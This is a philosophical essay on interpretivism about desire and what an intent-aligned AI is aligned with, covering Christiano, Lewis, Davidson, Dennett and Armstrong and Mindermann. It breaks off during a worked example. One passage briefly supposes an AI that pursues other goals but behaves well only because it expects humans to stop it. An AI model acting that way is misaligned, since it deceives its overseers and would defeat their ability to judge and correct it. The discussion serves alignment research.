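# Interpretivism about human values and what an aligned AI is aligned with

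## What motivational alignment compares, and what interpretivism says about it

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems whose aims or conduct agree with what people want. Interpretivism is the view in the philosophy of mind that to have a belief or a desire is to be correctly interpretable as having it. Interpretivism is relevant to alignment because one influential definition of alignment refers to what a human wants, and philosophers disagree about what kind of fact a want is.

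Alignment is a relation between two things. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) point out in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* that anyone who uses the word needs to say what has to be aligned and with what. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, also asks for whom a system is aligned, to what degree and by what standard.

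### Alignment as a matter of motives

Paul Christiano, who ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, defines alignment by the AI's motives. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) says an AI A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He compares the AI to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what H wants. The assistant might misread an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or foresee it and not know that H would mind. These mistakes don't make the assistant less aligned, because alignment in this sense depends on the assistant's motives, not on their knowledge or ability. Christiano even allows that an aligned AI might build an unaligned one while trying to build an aligned one. But if a system cannot even recognize H, he says it may be meaningless to ask whether it is aligned with H.

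In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano gave the property a more specific name, "intent alignment". It is also called motivational alignment. The person the AI acts for is called its principal.

Christiano's definition concerns what a principal wants an AI to do, which is narrower than what the principal wants. *What term do people use for the definition of alignment*, a question on the research discussion site Alignment Forum, gives the example of an employer who cares a great deal that someone looks after her parents but does not intend her employee to do it. An employee who left the office to sit with them would be serving one of her goals but neglecting the job.

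Many researchers define alignment by behavior instead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behavior, goals and values, and notes that the emphasis currently tends to be on behavior. Jha and colleagues describe a purely behavioral version, which they call Task Reliability, in which a system is aligned if it does what we want and misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible. They also describe a version based on effects on society. By that measure, a recommender system that maximizes clicks exactly as its designers wished can still be misaligned if it damages social cohesion or spreads falsehoods.

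The same system can be aligned under one of these definitions and misaligned under another. Christiano's earnest but ill-informed assistant is aligned by motive but misaligned by Task Reliability. A system that wants something else entirely, and behaves well because it expects humans to stop it otherwise, is misaligned by motive but aligned by Task Reliability for as long as it keeps behaving well. Outcomes are also a poor guide to motive. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) notes that an aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none.

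That paper draws a lesson from negligence law, which judges an action by what was knowable beforehand. An assessor of alignment should likewise determine the relevant intention before the outcome is known, since otherwise almost any harm can be called "unintended" afterwards. The advice is sound, but it assumes there is an intention to determine. The paper lists several things "intention" can refer to: an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome the user would have endorsed. An assessor can write down an instruction in advance, but for the rest, somebody has to say what the person's intention was, and on what grounds.

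### Wanting whatever someone else wants

Christiano's definition can be read in two ways, which philosophers call *de dicto* (roughly, "about what is said") and *de re* ("about the thing"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* gives the standard illustration, which comes from the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Read *de dicto*, "Ralph believes that someone is a spy" means that Ralph believes there are spies, as nearly everybody does. Read *de re*, it means that there is a particular person whom Ralph believes to be a spy.

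In Christiano's example, A thinks that H likes apples and goes to the store to buy some, but H really prefers oranges. A is trying to do what H wants *de dicto*, because A aims at "whatever H wants" and is only mistaken about what that is. But A is not trying to do what H wants *de re*, because H wants oranges and A is not trying to get them. Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading. He grants that the *de re* reading would be defensible, but thinks it includes extra problems that are less urgent and probably need quite different techniques.

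On the *de dicto* reading, A still has to find out what H wants. According to Christiano, whether A should ask about the fruit depends on how much the choice matters to H, how confident A already is, and how annoying the question would be. A can also misjudge whether to ask, for instance by not realizing that this was an acceptable moment to interrupt.

The fruit case is simple because nobody doubts that H prefers oranges. A can be wrong about that preference, and could probably discover it by asking H one question. But suppose H has no definite preference of the relevant kind. On the *de re* reading, there is then no particular thing for A to aim at. On the *de dicto* reading, A can still try to do what H wants, just as Ralph can believe there are spies in a town that has none, but it is unclear what would count as success.

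Christiano calls his definition "extremely imprecise". It is unclear how to apply words like "intention" and "motive" to an AI system. We cannot simply infer the system's motive from the objective that engineers trained it on. Evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that people are trying to maximize it. Christiano writes that "what H wants" is "even more problematic than 'trying'", and that clarifying it is part of the alignment problem. This can be reconciled with his insistence, earlier in the same post, that alignment is not the problem of working out which thing is right, if A has to find out that H prefers oranges, while whoever wants to build A has to say what it *is* for H to prefer oranges, clearly enough that an AI could act on the answer.

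### Two views of what a goal is

Suppose Joan, a nurse in Leeds, has applied for hospital jobs in Lisbon every spring for five years. She has turned down offers from three hospitals, each time for a decent reason: her mother's operation, a promotion, a lease with eight months left. One friend thinks Joan wants to move to Lisbon but loses her nerve when she gets an offer. Another thinks she wants to stay in Leeds and likes knowing she could leave. Joan says she wants to go. The first friend takes this literally, while the second thinks saying it is part of how she enjoys having the option.

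Suppose Joan now has an AI assistant that handles her correspondence, and a fourth offer arrives. If the first friend is right, an assistant trying to do what Joan wants has some reason to remind her what happened the last three times and press her to accept. If the second friend is right, it should draft a gracious refusal.

A realist about goals holds that a goal is a state inside the agent that exists independently of the best interpretation of her. The usual form of this view is representationalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains for beliefs. Someone who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites stores a representation of that fact, and recalling it days later causes him to mention it to his daughter. The encyclopedia estimates that most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the bulk of this picture. Applied to desires, it implies that a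 representation of life in Lisbon either does or does not function as a desire in Joan's mind. Her friends cannot inspect this representation, but its role in her mind determines whether one of them is right or both have missed something.

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) summarizes interpretivism, which some authors call interpretationism, as the view that to have beliefs and desires is for one's behavior, including speech, to be suitably interpretable as rational in light of them. Its most prominent defenders are Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, and David Lewis developed a related account. A realist says that the first friend's interpretation is correct because Joan has the desire, whereas an interpretivist says that Joan has the desire because the correct interpretation of everything she does and would do includes it.

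A weaker thesis, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take from the philosopher William Child, is that a creature has a desire if and only if it is suitably interpretable as having it. This leaves open which of the two makes the other true. It is the stronger, constitutive thesis that raises a problem for "what H wants", because it leaves no further fact against which the interpretation could be checked.

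An onlooker can still be wrong about Joan's goals. An attribution, meaning the assignment of a goal, belief or bias to an agent by some standard of interpretation, can be false. By any sensible standard, it is false that Joan is trying to become an astronaut. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares beliefs to the equator. No red stripe runs through the Congo, but it is still true that some countries lie on the equator and others don't. Not everything that moves has goals, either. Dennett answers the worry that thermometers might turn out to have desires by saying that such attributions count only where they explain a thing better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact would.

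Interpretivism is a natural view for people who think about machines. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants are programs that use a language model to remember and plan. One inhabitant's starting description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It then invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. Without the goal, little would unify this long string of conversations, which is the sort of evidence an interpretivist looks for. A realist can be satisfied too, because the agent's memory holds a written record of the goal.

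*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) considers the objection that an AI system's outputs may not reflect any stable inner state that plays the role of a belief. It replies that, by Dennett's criterion, the usefulness of ascribing agency to such systems is at least good evidence that they really are agents.

Davidson and Dennett were offering a theory of people, so it applies to the principal's wants as well as the machine's goals. Someone who accepts it only for machines can still treat the principal's wants as solid facts that the machine's goals match or miss. But Joan has no memory file that we could open, and if the theory is right about her, opening one would not settle what she wants anyway.

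### Dividing conduct into wants and competence

Joan's two friends disagree about both what she wants and how well she pursues it. The first thinks she has an ambitious goal and a weakness in pursuing it, while the second thinks she has a modest goal and no significant weakness. Each friend has adjusted their views of her goal and her weakness to fit together.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, supply vocabulary for this. A *policy* is a complete description of what an agent does in every situation, including situations that never come up. A *reward function* represents what the agent wants by giving each action in each situation a score (between −1 and 1 in their set-up). A *planner* takes in a reward function and outputs a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. An ideal planner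 would find the best course of action for any reward function, while a human planner includes tendencies to forget, procrastinate and panic. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π the policy, then p(R) = π. Any pair of p and R that yields the agent's policy is one *reading* of that agent.

On the first friend's reading, Joan's reward function scores life in Lisbon highly, and her planner gets her through the application forms but fails when she has to sign. On the second friend's reading, her reward function scores living in Leeds with an offer in hand highest, and her planner is nearly faultless. Both combinations of reward function and planner produce the same policy, which is to apply in the spring and decline in the summer.

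More observation may not settle which friend is right. Suppose that a colleague, by a misunderstanding, accepts the fourth offer in Joan's name. The first friend would expect Joan to feel some relief, and the second would expect dismay. But if Joan is dismayed, the first friend can attribute this to the same nerves and add it to the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even knowing the entire policy, which leaves nothing more to learn by watching, does not single out one reading.

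### Missing evidence and missing facts

There are two ways to interpret such a stand-off. The first is as *underdetermination*, which means that the evidence does not settle which of several claims is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives an example. Suppose I know that you spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. I can work out that you did not buy six oranges, but not whether you bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. There is still a fact about what is in your bag, and I could learn it by looking inside.

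*Indeterminacy* means that no fact makes one of the claims true and the others false. The classic case is Quine's, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*. A translator hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. She can translate the word as "rabbit" or as "undetached rabbit-part", and since the one is never present without the other, the speakers' assent and dissent fit both. Quine concluded that there is no determinate reference for her to discover, so better evidence would not settle the matter. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that this was only underdetermination, which affects every science and gives no reason to doubt that there are facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that Chomsky had missed the distinction, which is that translation stays open even given the whole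 truth about nature.

For a realist, Joan's case is like the bag of fruit. The friends lack evidence, perhaps evidence they could never get, about a state that exists regardless. An interpretivist can also say that the friends lack evidence in some cases. If Joan's reaction to the colleague's blunder, along with many other things she would do or say, makes one reading better by the right standard, then that reading gives her goal and the friends had not seen enough. But if the two readings would still tie given all the evidence, the interpretivist has nothing further to appeal to. Davidson and Dennett both accept that in at least some such cases there may be no fact about which reading is "really" correct. Interpretivism therefore makes human goals depend on a standard of interpretation, but does not by itself make them indeterminate. How many readings meet the standard depends on how much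 it demands.

Joan's assistant has to deal with a letter from Lisbon. By Christiano's definition, it is aligned if it is trying to do what she wants. An interpretivist will say that what the assistant is trying to do depends on the best interpretation of the assistant, and what Joan wants depends on the best interpretation of Joan. If the human side is a matter of interpretation too, what two things does alignment match, and is anything lost?

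## How interpretation could settle what a person wants

Both friends' interpretations fit Joan's conduct, so interpretivists have to say what else makes an interpretation correct. The philosophers who developed the view each proposed further requirements, and they disagree about whether exactly one interpretation meets them.

### From the physical facts to a person's mind

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we want to get to know a man called Karl. We start out knowing nothing about his beliefs, his desires or what he means by his words. But we know everything about him as a physical system: how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the state of every particle in his body, his physical history, and how all this would have gone in other circumstances. From these facts we have to work out Karl's beliefs and desires, both as we would express them and as he would, and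 what his sentences mean.

Nobody could carry out this task. Lewis is asking how the physical facts about Karl determine the facts about his mind, not offering a method for getting to know people. He assumes that the physical facts settle the mental ones as far as anything does, so two physically identical Karls could not want different things.

Lewis's answer draws on common sense, which he thinks contains a theory of persons. The theory consists of platitudes about how belief, desire, perception and action normally go together, and he takes it to define the words "belief" and "desire". Something counts as Karl's system of beliefs and desires if it roughly fits the theory. Lewis extracts six principles from the theory, two of which bear directly on what Karl wants.

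The Rationalization Principle requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, he should have beliefs and desires that make raising it a good idea. Lewis hopes to state this in terms of decision theory. Karl's action should have the highest expected utility of all the actions he could have taken. An action's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is.

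The Principle of Charity requires that Karl believe what he ought to believe and desire what he ought to desire. Lewis says we have to judge this by our own opinions, since we can hardly use opinions we don't hold. But Karl need not agree with us about everything. In the version Lewis prefers, some common way of learning from evidence would lead to our beliefs given our lives, and to approximately Karl's beliefs given his. Likewise, some common set of basic values would lead to our desires given our beliefs, and to approximately Karl's desires given his. The match need only be approximate, to allow for differences in upbringing, such as whether Karl was taught to like raw eel.

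Charity matters a great deal for desires, because with Rationalization alone we could explain anything Karl did by saying he had a basic desire to do exactly that.

The other four principles concern language. Karl should normally try to speak truthfully, his beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say, the rules that give his sentences their meanings should be finite and reasonably simple, and his attitudes should be the same whether we state them in his language or in ours. Lewis is inclined to first assign beliefs and desires by applying Rationalization and Charity to all of Karl's behavior, including the sounds he makes, and then use these four principles to work out what the sounds mean. An interpreter using this method would at first give Joan's statement that she wants to move to Lisbon no more authority than the rest of her behavior.

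Lewis leaves open how many solutions there are. He grants that perhaps none satisfies every principle perfectly, and that different compromises may then give different answers. Possible examples are "the confused desires of a compulsive thief" and perhaps Joan's desires. If she wants to move, she keeps acting against her strongest desire, which fits poorly with Rationalization. If she wants to stay, she keeps telling people something false about herself, which fits poorly with the principle that beliefs show in speech. Lewis gives no rule for weighing one principle against the other.

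But he won't accept that two solutions could both fit all the principles perfectly and still differ on what Karl wants. If someone proved that the known principles allow this, he would conclude "that we have not yet found all the constraints". He calls this a credo and doesn't argue for it.

### More than behavior

Lewis described himself as a "robust realist about beliefs and desires", by which he meant that they are inner states that cause behavior. A desire, for Lewis, is whatever inner state plays a certain causal role, with typical causes and effects. Its content, such as "that I move to Lisbon", is a label we use to keep track of that role, much as we use numbers to keep track of temperatures. Philosophers often describe Lewis as deriving people's attitudes from their behavior and evidence alone. Elliott (2023) argues in *Radical Misinterpretation* that this is a mistake, although Lewis's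 1974 article makes it an easy one to make. Lewis began that article as a conversation with Davidson, and later called it too behavioristic.

In his later work, Lewis relied on two groups of principles. The principles of fit match labels to causal roles. A role includes what the person would do if they had different evidence. Elliott notes that Karl can therefore be afraid of clowns even if he never meets one, because the sight of a red nose would make him run. Several quite different labelings may fit equally well. An interpreter then uses the principles of humanity to choose among them, presuming that people have attitudes that are reasonable for someone who has lived their life. This presumption counts against attributing unintelligible basic desires, such as Lewis's example of a craving for a saucer of mud.

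The relevant causal role is the one a state typically plays in creatures of the same kind. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, compares Karl to a faulty pocket calculator. In all calculators of that model, a certain hardware state stores a particular number in register 17. The state has unusual effects in the faulty one, but we still say that the number is in the register, because that is what the state is for in that model. Similarly, Karl might desire fame even if the best interpretation of Karl alone would not include that desire.

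A state that leads most people to pack their bags could lead Joan to write a polite refusal, and on Lewis's theory it might still be a desire to move. To find out whether it is, we would need facts about her brain and other people's, because a complete description of her conduct would not be enough.

Elliott also denies that Lewis wanted to make people out to be as rational as possible. It is common sense that people make mistakes, and Lewis asked only for "a modicum of rationality". An interpreter may therefore attribute a failure of nerve to Joan, especially if such failures are common.

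Lewis allows that several schemes of interpretation could tie for best. If they conflict, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate to the extent of the conflict. Lewis suggests that we could then credit Karl with only the desires that all the tied schemes assign him or, "more daringly", with every desire that any of them assigns. Joan's friends agree that she likes getting offers, so on the first policy we can say that she wants offers, but not that she wants to move or that she wants to stay.

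It is debatable whether any of this is interpretivism. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, says that Lewis is certainly not an interpretivist, because Lewis asks how some facts determine others rather than what an interpreter would conclude. Elliott thinks the answer depends on how one defines the term. Either way, Lewis makes standards of reasonableness part of what it is to want something.

### Beliefs, desires and meanings together

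Davidson gives the interpreter a larger role. In a sentence Byrne quotes, Davidson says there is nothing to learn about a speaker's meanings and beliefs beyond what "a fully informed interpreter" could know.

His interpreter can't discover these things one at a time. Suppose a stranger says "es regnet" whenever it rains. We could guess what the words mean if we knew what he believed at those moments, and we could tell what he believed if we knew what the words mean, but we start out knowing neither. Desires are also hard to identify separately from beliefs. A man who carries an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sun and want shade. Davidson concludes that we have to assign beliefs, desires and meanings together, and that we can do so only by assuming that the person is largely consistent and largely right. He also thinks that a person must have endless true beliefs about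 an object to have any belief about it.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, describe how Davidson thought an interpreter could begin to interpret a speaker. She first observes which of two sentences the speaker would prefer to be true, without knowing what either means. From the pattern of these preferences, she identifies the expression that means "not both", which she can use to define the other logical connectives. She then uses decision theory to work out how strongly the speaker believes each sentence. Finally, she assigns meanings so that as many as possible of the sentences the speaker holds true are true.

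Davidson accepts that we can interpret someone in different, equally good ways, but he compares these to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, takes him to mean that whenever two interpreters disagree about something of substance, at least one is wrong. The comparison works for interpretations that we can convert into each other, but no formula converts a desire to leave Leeds into a desire to stay. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson note that other critics have doubted that the indeterminacy in Davidson's theory is so superficial.

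### Prediction as the test

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) starts with systems whose behavior we can sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, such as a chess computer. We could try to predict the computer's next move from its physics (the physical stance) or its program (the design stance), but both methods are too complicated to be practical. It is much easier to treat the computer as an opponent that wants to win and can see the board, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance.

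In *True Believers*, Dennett goes further and says that to really have a belief is to be a system for which that belief occurs in "the best (most predictive) interpretation". He distinguishes this from two cruder views. On one, having a particular belief is like having a particular virus, which is an objective matter of what is inside the person. On the other, it is like having style or talent, which depends on what you're interested in.

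Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) explains how there can be a middle position. A pattern in some data is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than an item-by-item list. Beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in what people do. A short description can be useful even if it gets some cases wrong, and two short descriptions may get different cases wrong. Dennett therefore allows that two schemes of interpretation could both be compact and reliable over the long run and still disagree on crucial cases. There would then be no deeper fact about which scheme gives the person's real beliefs. Curry reports that Dennett calls this possibility "metaphysically important" but "practically negligible".

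Byrne objects that the interpreter Davidson and Dennett describe would miss too much. Suppose you glimpse a rabbit on a walk, think "a rabbit", show no sign of having seen it, and have forgotten it by the time you get home. You believed a rabbit was there, but nothing you did reveals it. To detect the belief, the interpreter would have to know what you *would* have done, for instance if you had met a rabbit hunter around the next bend. Ordinary people and anthropologists don't have such knowledge, so an interpreter who did would no longer be an idealized version of either. The objection doesn't apply to Lewis's problem about Karl, because Lewis includes such facts in the physical description from the start.

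### What a representation theorem proves

Lewis and Davidson both relied on decision theory, and decision theorists have proved results that seem to offer an interpreter exactly what she needs. Suppose that we know, for any two prospects, which one Joan prefers. A representation theorem says that if her preferences satisfy certain axioms, they fit a pair of functions, a probability function P for her beliefs and a utility function U for her desires. One of the axioms is that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. She then prefers one prospect to another exactly when it has the higher expected utility. In the version that Davidson and Lewis had in mind, due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, the utility of a proposition X is the average utility of the possible worlds *w* in which X is true, weighted by their probability given X:

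U(X) = Σ P(*w* | X) · U(*w*)

The theorem shows that we can represent Joan as having these beliefs and desires. To conclude that she really has them, an interpretivist has to add that having beliefs and desires just is being representable in this way.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that interpretivists can't rest their view on such theorems. One problem is that Jeffrey's axioms don't single out one probability function. Preferences fix the product of probability and utility, but not each of them separately. Suppose Joan is waiting to hear from a hospital, and set zero at the value of learning nothing new. Here are two assignments of beliefs and desires to her:

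| Result | Assignment A: probability, utility | Assignment B: probability, utility | Product in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | 0.2, 2 | 0.4, 1 | 0.4 |
| Postponement | 0.3, 0 | 0.3, 0 | 0 |
| Rejection | 0.5, −0.8 | 0.3, −1.33 | −0.4 |

Both assignments rank an offer above a postponement and a postponement above a rejection. They also agree on every combination, such as "an offer or a postponement" against "a postponement or a rejection". But on assignment A Joan thinks an offer less likely than a postponement, and on B she thinks it more likely. On A an offer would please her more than a rejection would disappoint her, and on B it is the other way around. None of her preferences among these prospects tells us which is right. (To get from A to B, multiply each probability by 1 + *c*U and divide each utility by the same number. Here *c* is 0.5, but any *c* that keeps all the probabilities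 positive would do.)

Theorists have tried to remove this slack in several ways, and Hattiangadi and Stefánsson find a drawback in each. Leonard Savage's theorem yields a single probability function, but only for people with preferences over a vast range of acts, many of them impossible, and ordinary people don't have such preferences. Even a recent, weaker version requires an act that has the same consequence whether a meteorite kills everyone or humanity lasts another 200,000 years. Other theorists start with more information, for example about which of two events the person thinks more likely, but the interpreter has no access to this information and was supposed to find it out.

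Elliott replies that Lewis never claimed that preferences alone determine beliefs and desires. Evidence counts too, so if Joan has read that the hospital postpones most of its decisions, that favors assignment A. Elliott also doubts that we can read preferences off choices. Suppose Karl is cycling toward someone in the wrong lane. He would most like to change lanes, next to carry on and let the other rider go around him, and least of all to stop. To test whether he prefers carrying on to stopping, we take away the option of changing lanes. But Karl may then suspect that the other cyclist can't change lanes either and decide to stop, in which case his choice doesn't reveal his original preference.

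Elliott seems to be right about Lewis. The objection is more damaging to Davidson, whose interpreter needs a theorem of this kind before she can assign any meanings. But Elliott's defense makes Lewis's theory depend on the principles of fit and humanity, and Elliott grants that Lewis only sketched these. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson also assume that there is a fact about which of two things a person believes more strongly, and that a good theory must recover it. An interpretivist could answer that there is sometimes no such fact, but she would have to say this about many cases in which nobody feels at all undecided.

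### Making people as rational as possible

Robert Williams develops a more recent version in *The Metaphysics of Representation*. Pautz (2021) illustrates it with Sally, an early human who lived before language and who sees a ripe tomato and picks it. Williams first derives the contents of her perception and decision from biological function. A state whose function is to respond to round red things represents a round red thing. He then assigns beliefs and desires to the inner states between perception and action, choosing the assignment that makes Sally most rational overall. Being rational in this sense includes responding to good reasons as well as choosing means that fit one's ends. What Sally sees gives her a reason to believe that there is a tomato, so she is more rational if she believes this than if she thinks it is a chunk of mud and plans to eat mud, though either could explain why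 she picks it. Once people have language, the meanings of their words come from their beliefs.

Lewis would also reject the mud interpretation, but he requires only a modicum of rationality, while Williams requires the maximum. The difference could matter for Joan. Other things being equal, maximizing rationality favors the friend who thinks Joan likes having the option and exercises it flawlessly. The other friend has a better chance of being right if we expect ordinary human weakness.

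Pautz is sympathetic to interpretivism about simple beliefs and desires, but has three worries about Williams's version. One is that it neglects conscious experience. Someone in terrible pain has a reason to want it to stop, and Pautz thinks experiences like this help determine what people want.

Pautz also worries that Williams makes beliefs and desires depend too much on hidden facts about the brain. Williams requires a separate inner state for each belief and each desire. Pautz imagines two early humans with the same experiences and the same dispositions. One has these separate states, while the other has a neural network that doesn't divide up that way. On Williams's theory, the second one believes and wants nothing. Pautz finds this implausible because a person who switched between the two kinds of brain every hour wouldn't notice any change.

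Pautz also argues that some beliefs require a public language, whereas Williams holds that all belief is more basic than public language. For example, no early human without a public language could have believed that there are at least 1,920,762,973 people on Earth. Pautz suggests that we have simple beliefs because of our experiences and behavior, and sophisticated ones because we accept sentences that express them. If the same is true of desires, Joan's words deserve more weight than Lewis's preferred method gives them at the start, because a person without language could not want a permanent contract at a hospital in Lisbon.

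### Attributors with different aims

Each theory so far gives interpretation a single aim, whether to make people intelligible, predictable or rational. Curry doubts that interpretation has a single aim. He describes a Catholic parishioner who says she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing" but attends mass every Sunday and recites the creed. Her deacon takes her at her word and says she doesn't believe in the resurrection. Her priest says she does, because he regards participation in the life of the church as the surest sign of belief. The deacon and the priest agree about everything she thinks, feels and does, but disagree about which pattern of thinking, feeling and acting amounts to belief. Curry holds that both can be right.

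Curry cites research in psychology to support this. People appear to have more detailed models of the beliefs of members of their own group than of outsiders, and members of collectivist cultures are less likely to attribute abnormal beliefs to their compatriots. People also attribute beliefs for many reasons besides understanding and prediction, such as judging others, keeping them in line and managing reputations. Curry sees no reason why the same pattern should count as the belief for all of these purposes.

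This evidence shows that people's standards vary, but not that all the standards are correct. Davidson could say that the priest or the deacon is using a poor standard. Someone else might say that the two men mean slightly different things by "believe" and so don't disagree. Curry's best support is that the two men already agree on every fact about the parishioner's conduct and experience, so anyone who thinks one of them is mistaken has to say what the mistake is about. Curry expects such cases to be the exception, because upbringing and social pressure teach people to attribute beliefs in much the same way.

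### One reading, several, or one for each purpose

Call a reading *admissible* if it satisfies the chosen standard of interpretation as well as any rival does. Interpretivism then comes in three forms.

In the single-reading form, the right standard leaves exactly one admissible reading of each person. This is Davidson's view as Curry understands it, and Williams's standard is meant to achieve it. Lewis expresses a similar hope in his credo for readings that fit perfectly. Joan either wants to move to Lisbon or she doesn't, and at least one of her friends is wrong, although nobody may ever have enough facts to tell which.

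In the plural form, there is still one standard, but several readings can tie for first place. Dennett accepts this, and so does Lewis in his postscripts. If the friends' readings tie, the only facts about what Joan wants are the ones the readings agree on. A person's reason for asking what Joan wants doesn't break the tie.

The purpose-relative form extends Curry's view from beliefs to desires. On this view, the standard for whether a person wants something depends on who is asking and why, and the question has no definite answer until both are specified. A recruiter deciding whether to keep Joan's file open and a sister worried that Joan is unhappy may look for different patterns when they ask whether she wants to move, so one could truly say no and the other yes.

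## Why behavior alone cannot separate values from rationality

Lewis, Davidson and Williams all require an interpretation to do more than fit what a person does. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if fitting behavior were the only requirement, an interpretation could assign a person any goals at all, and that a preference for simple interpretations would not reliably pick out the sensible ones. Their 2018 paper, from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, is about inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for working out from someone's behavior what they want.

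### Inferring rewards from a rational agent

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies a reward function and a program learns by trial and error to score well on it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program observes a person's actions and looks for a reward function that would explain them. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the method to work by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000 and compare it with a branch of econometrics that has the same goal. Both fields assume that people are rational, meaning that their choices maximize expected reward given their beliefs. This can work well. Engineers at Google Maps inferred from 110 million trips how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

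Even a perfectly rational agent's behavior fits more than one reward function. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Scoring four outcomes 1, 2, 3 and 4 is equivalent to scoring them 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by the same positive number never changes which behavior is best. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this representational unidentifiability and compare it to the choice between dollars and cents. They also apply the term to a reward function that scores every outcome the same. Every behavior is equally good under that function, so no observation can rule out that an agent is indifferent to everything.

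A more serious ambiguity arises when the observer has seen too little behavior. Suppose a mouse in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. Perhaps it wants only what is at x, or it also likes square y, which lies on the way. An experimenter can find out by moving the walls. If the mouse goes to y when y is four steps away and x is eleven, it likes y too, and the distances give some idea how much.

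Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can set up any environment can recover a rational agent's reward function to any desired accuracy, except for its units, unless the agent is indifferent between all outcomes. The experimenter first has the agent choose between pairs of outcomes until she knows which it ranks best and worst. For each remaining outcome, she then offers a choice between that outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and worst, adjusting the odds until the agent switches. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of outcomes. Varied environments matter in practice too. In simulated mazes of 100 squares, where the highest reward was 10, the best method that used a single maze misjudged the reward of some square by more than 5.

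All of this assumes that the agent is rational. When the mouse goes to y, the experimenter concludes that it prefers y at that distance. But if mice get lost or give in to nearby temptations, a mouse that wanted x could take the same path. In another maze, the experimenter could again explain the mouse's path by preference or by error. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore treat irrationality as a separate source of ambiguity, which may remain even if we observe the agent in more environments.

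### Any goals fit any behavior

In their formal setting, a person acts in an environment with a set of states S, a finite set of actions A, a fixed starting state and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action. As in Joan's case, a reward function R scores each action in each state, and a planner p turns any reward function into a policy π.

A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the policy π if p(R) = π. The observer's task is to find the right compatible pair. To separate this task from the ordinary difficulty of collecting data, Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows the environment and the complete policy. (It is not much of a restriction that the action depends only on the current state, since a state can include everything that has happened so far.)

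Their Theorem 1 has two parts. For every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. For every planner p that can produce π, some reward function R satisfies p(R) = π.

The first part holds because, for any π and any R, the planner p that outputs π whatever reward function it receives satisfies p(R) = π. The second part holds by definition, since a planner p can produce π only if p(R) = π for at least one R.

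The proof is trivial, as noted in the paper, but its consequence is important. Compatibility with Joan's behavior does not rule out the idea that she is trying to become an astronaut, although any sensible standard of interpretation would. We can combine a reward function that scores only space travel with a planner that makes a person apply for nursing jobs in Lisbon regardless of what she wants. This pair fits everything Joan has done and everything she would do.

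Observation does rule out pairs that predict the wrong behavior, but it can't change the relative odds of the pairs that remain. To calculate how well a reward function explains a policy, the observer has to consider every planner the person might have:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

The sum runs over all planners, and P(p) is the probability the observer gives to each one before seeing any behavior. Without P(p), the observer can't calculate the sum. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is loose, since whether Joan wants to move is not a question about what she ought to do. But calling one of her actions a mistake means judging it by a standard, and a list of her actions doesn't include that standard.

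### A person who saves when rested

A smaller case than Joan's makes it possible to work everything out. Ruth has some spare money each evening, which she can save or spend. She saves it when she is rested and spends it when she is tired. There are two states, with one choice in each. Here are three readings of her:

- Reading A: Ruth wants to save and fails when tired. Saving scores 1 and spending scores 0. Her planner picks the higher-scoring action when she is rested and the lower-scoring one when she is tired.
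- Reading B: Ruth wants exactly what she does. Saving when rested and spending when tired each score 1, and the two things she doesn't do score 0. Her planner always picks the higher-scoring action.
- Reading C: Ruth wants not to save. Saving scores −1 and spending scores 0. Her planner picks the lower-scoring action when she is rested and the higher-scoring one when she is tired.

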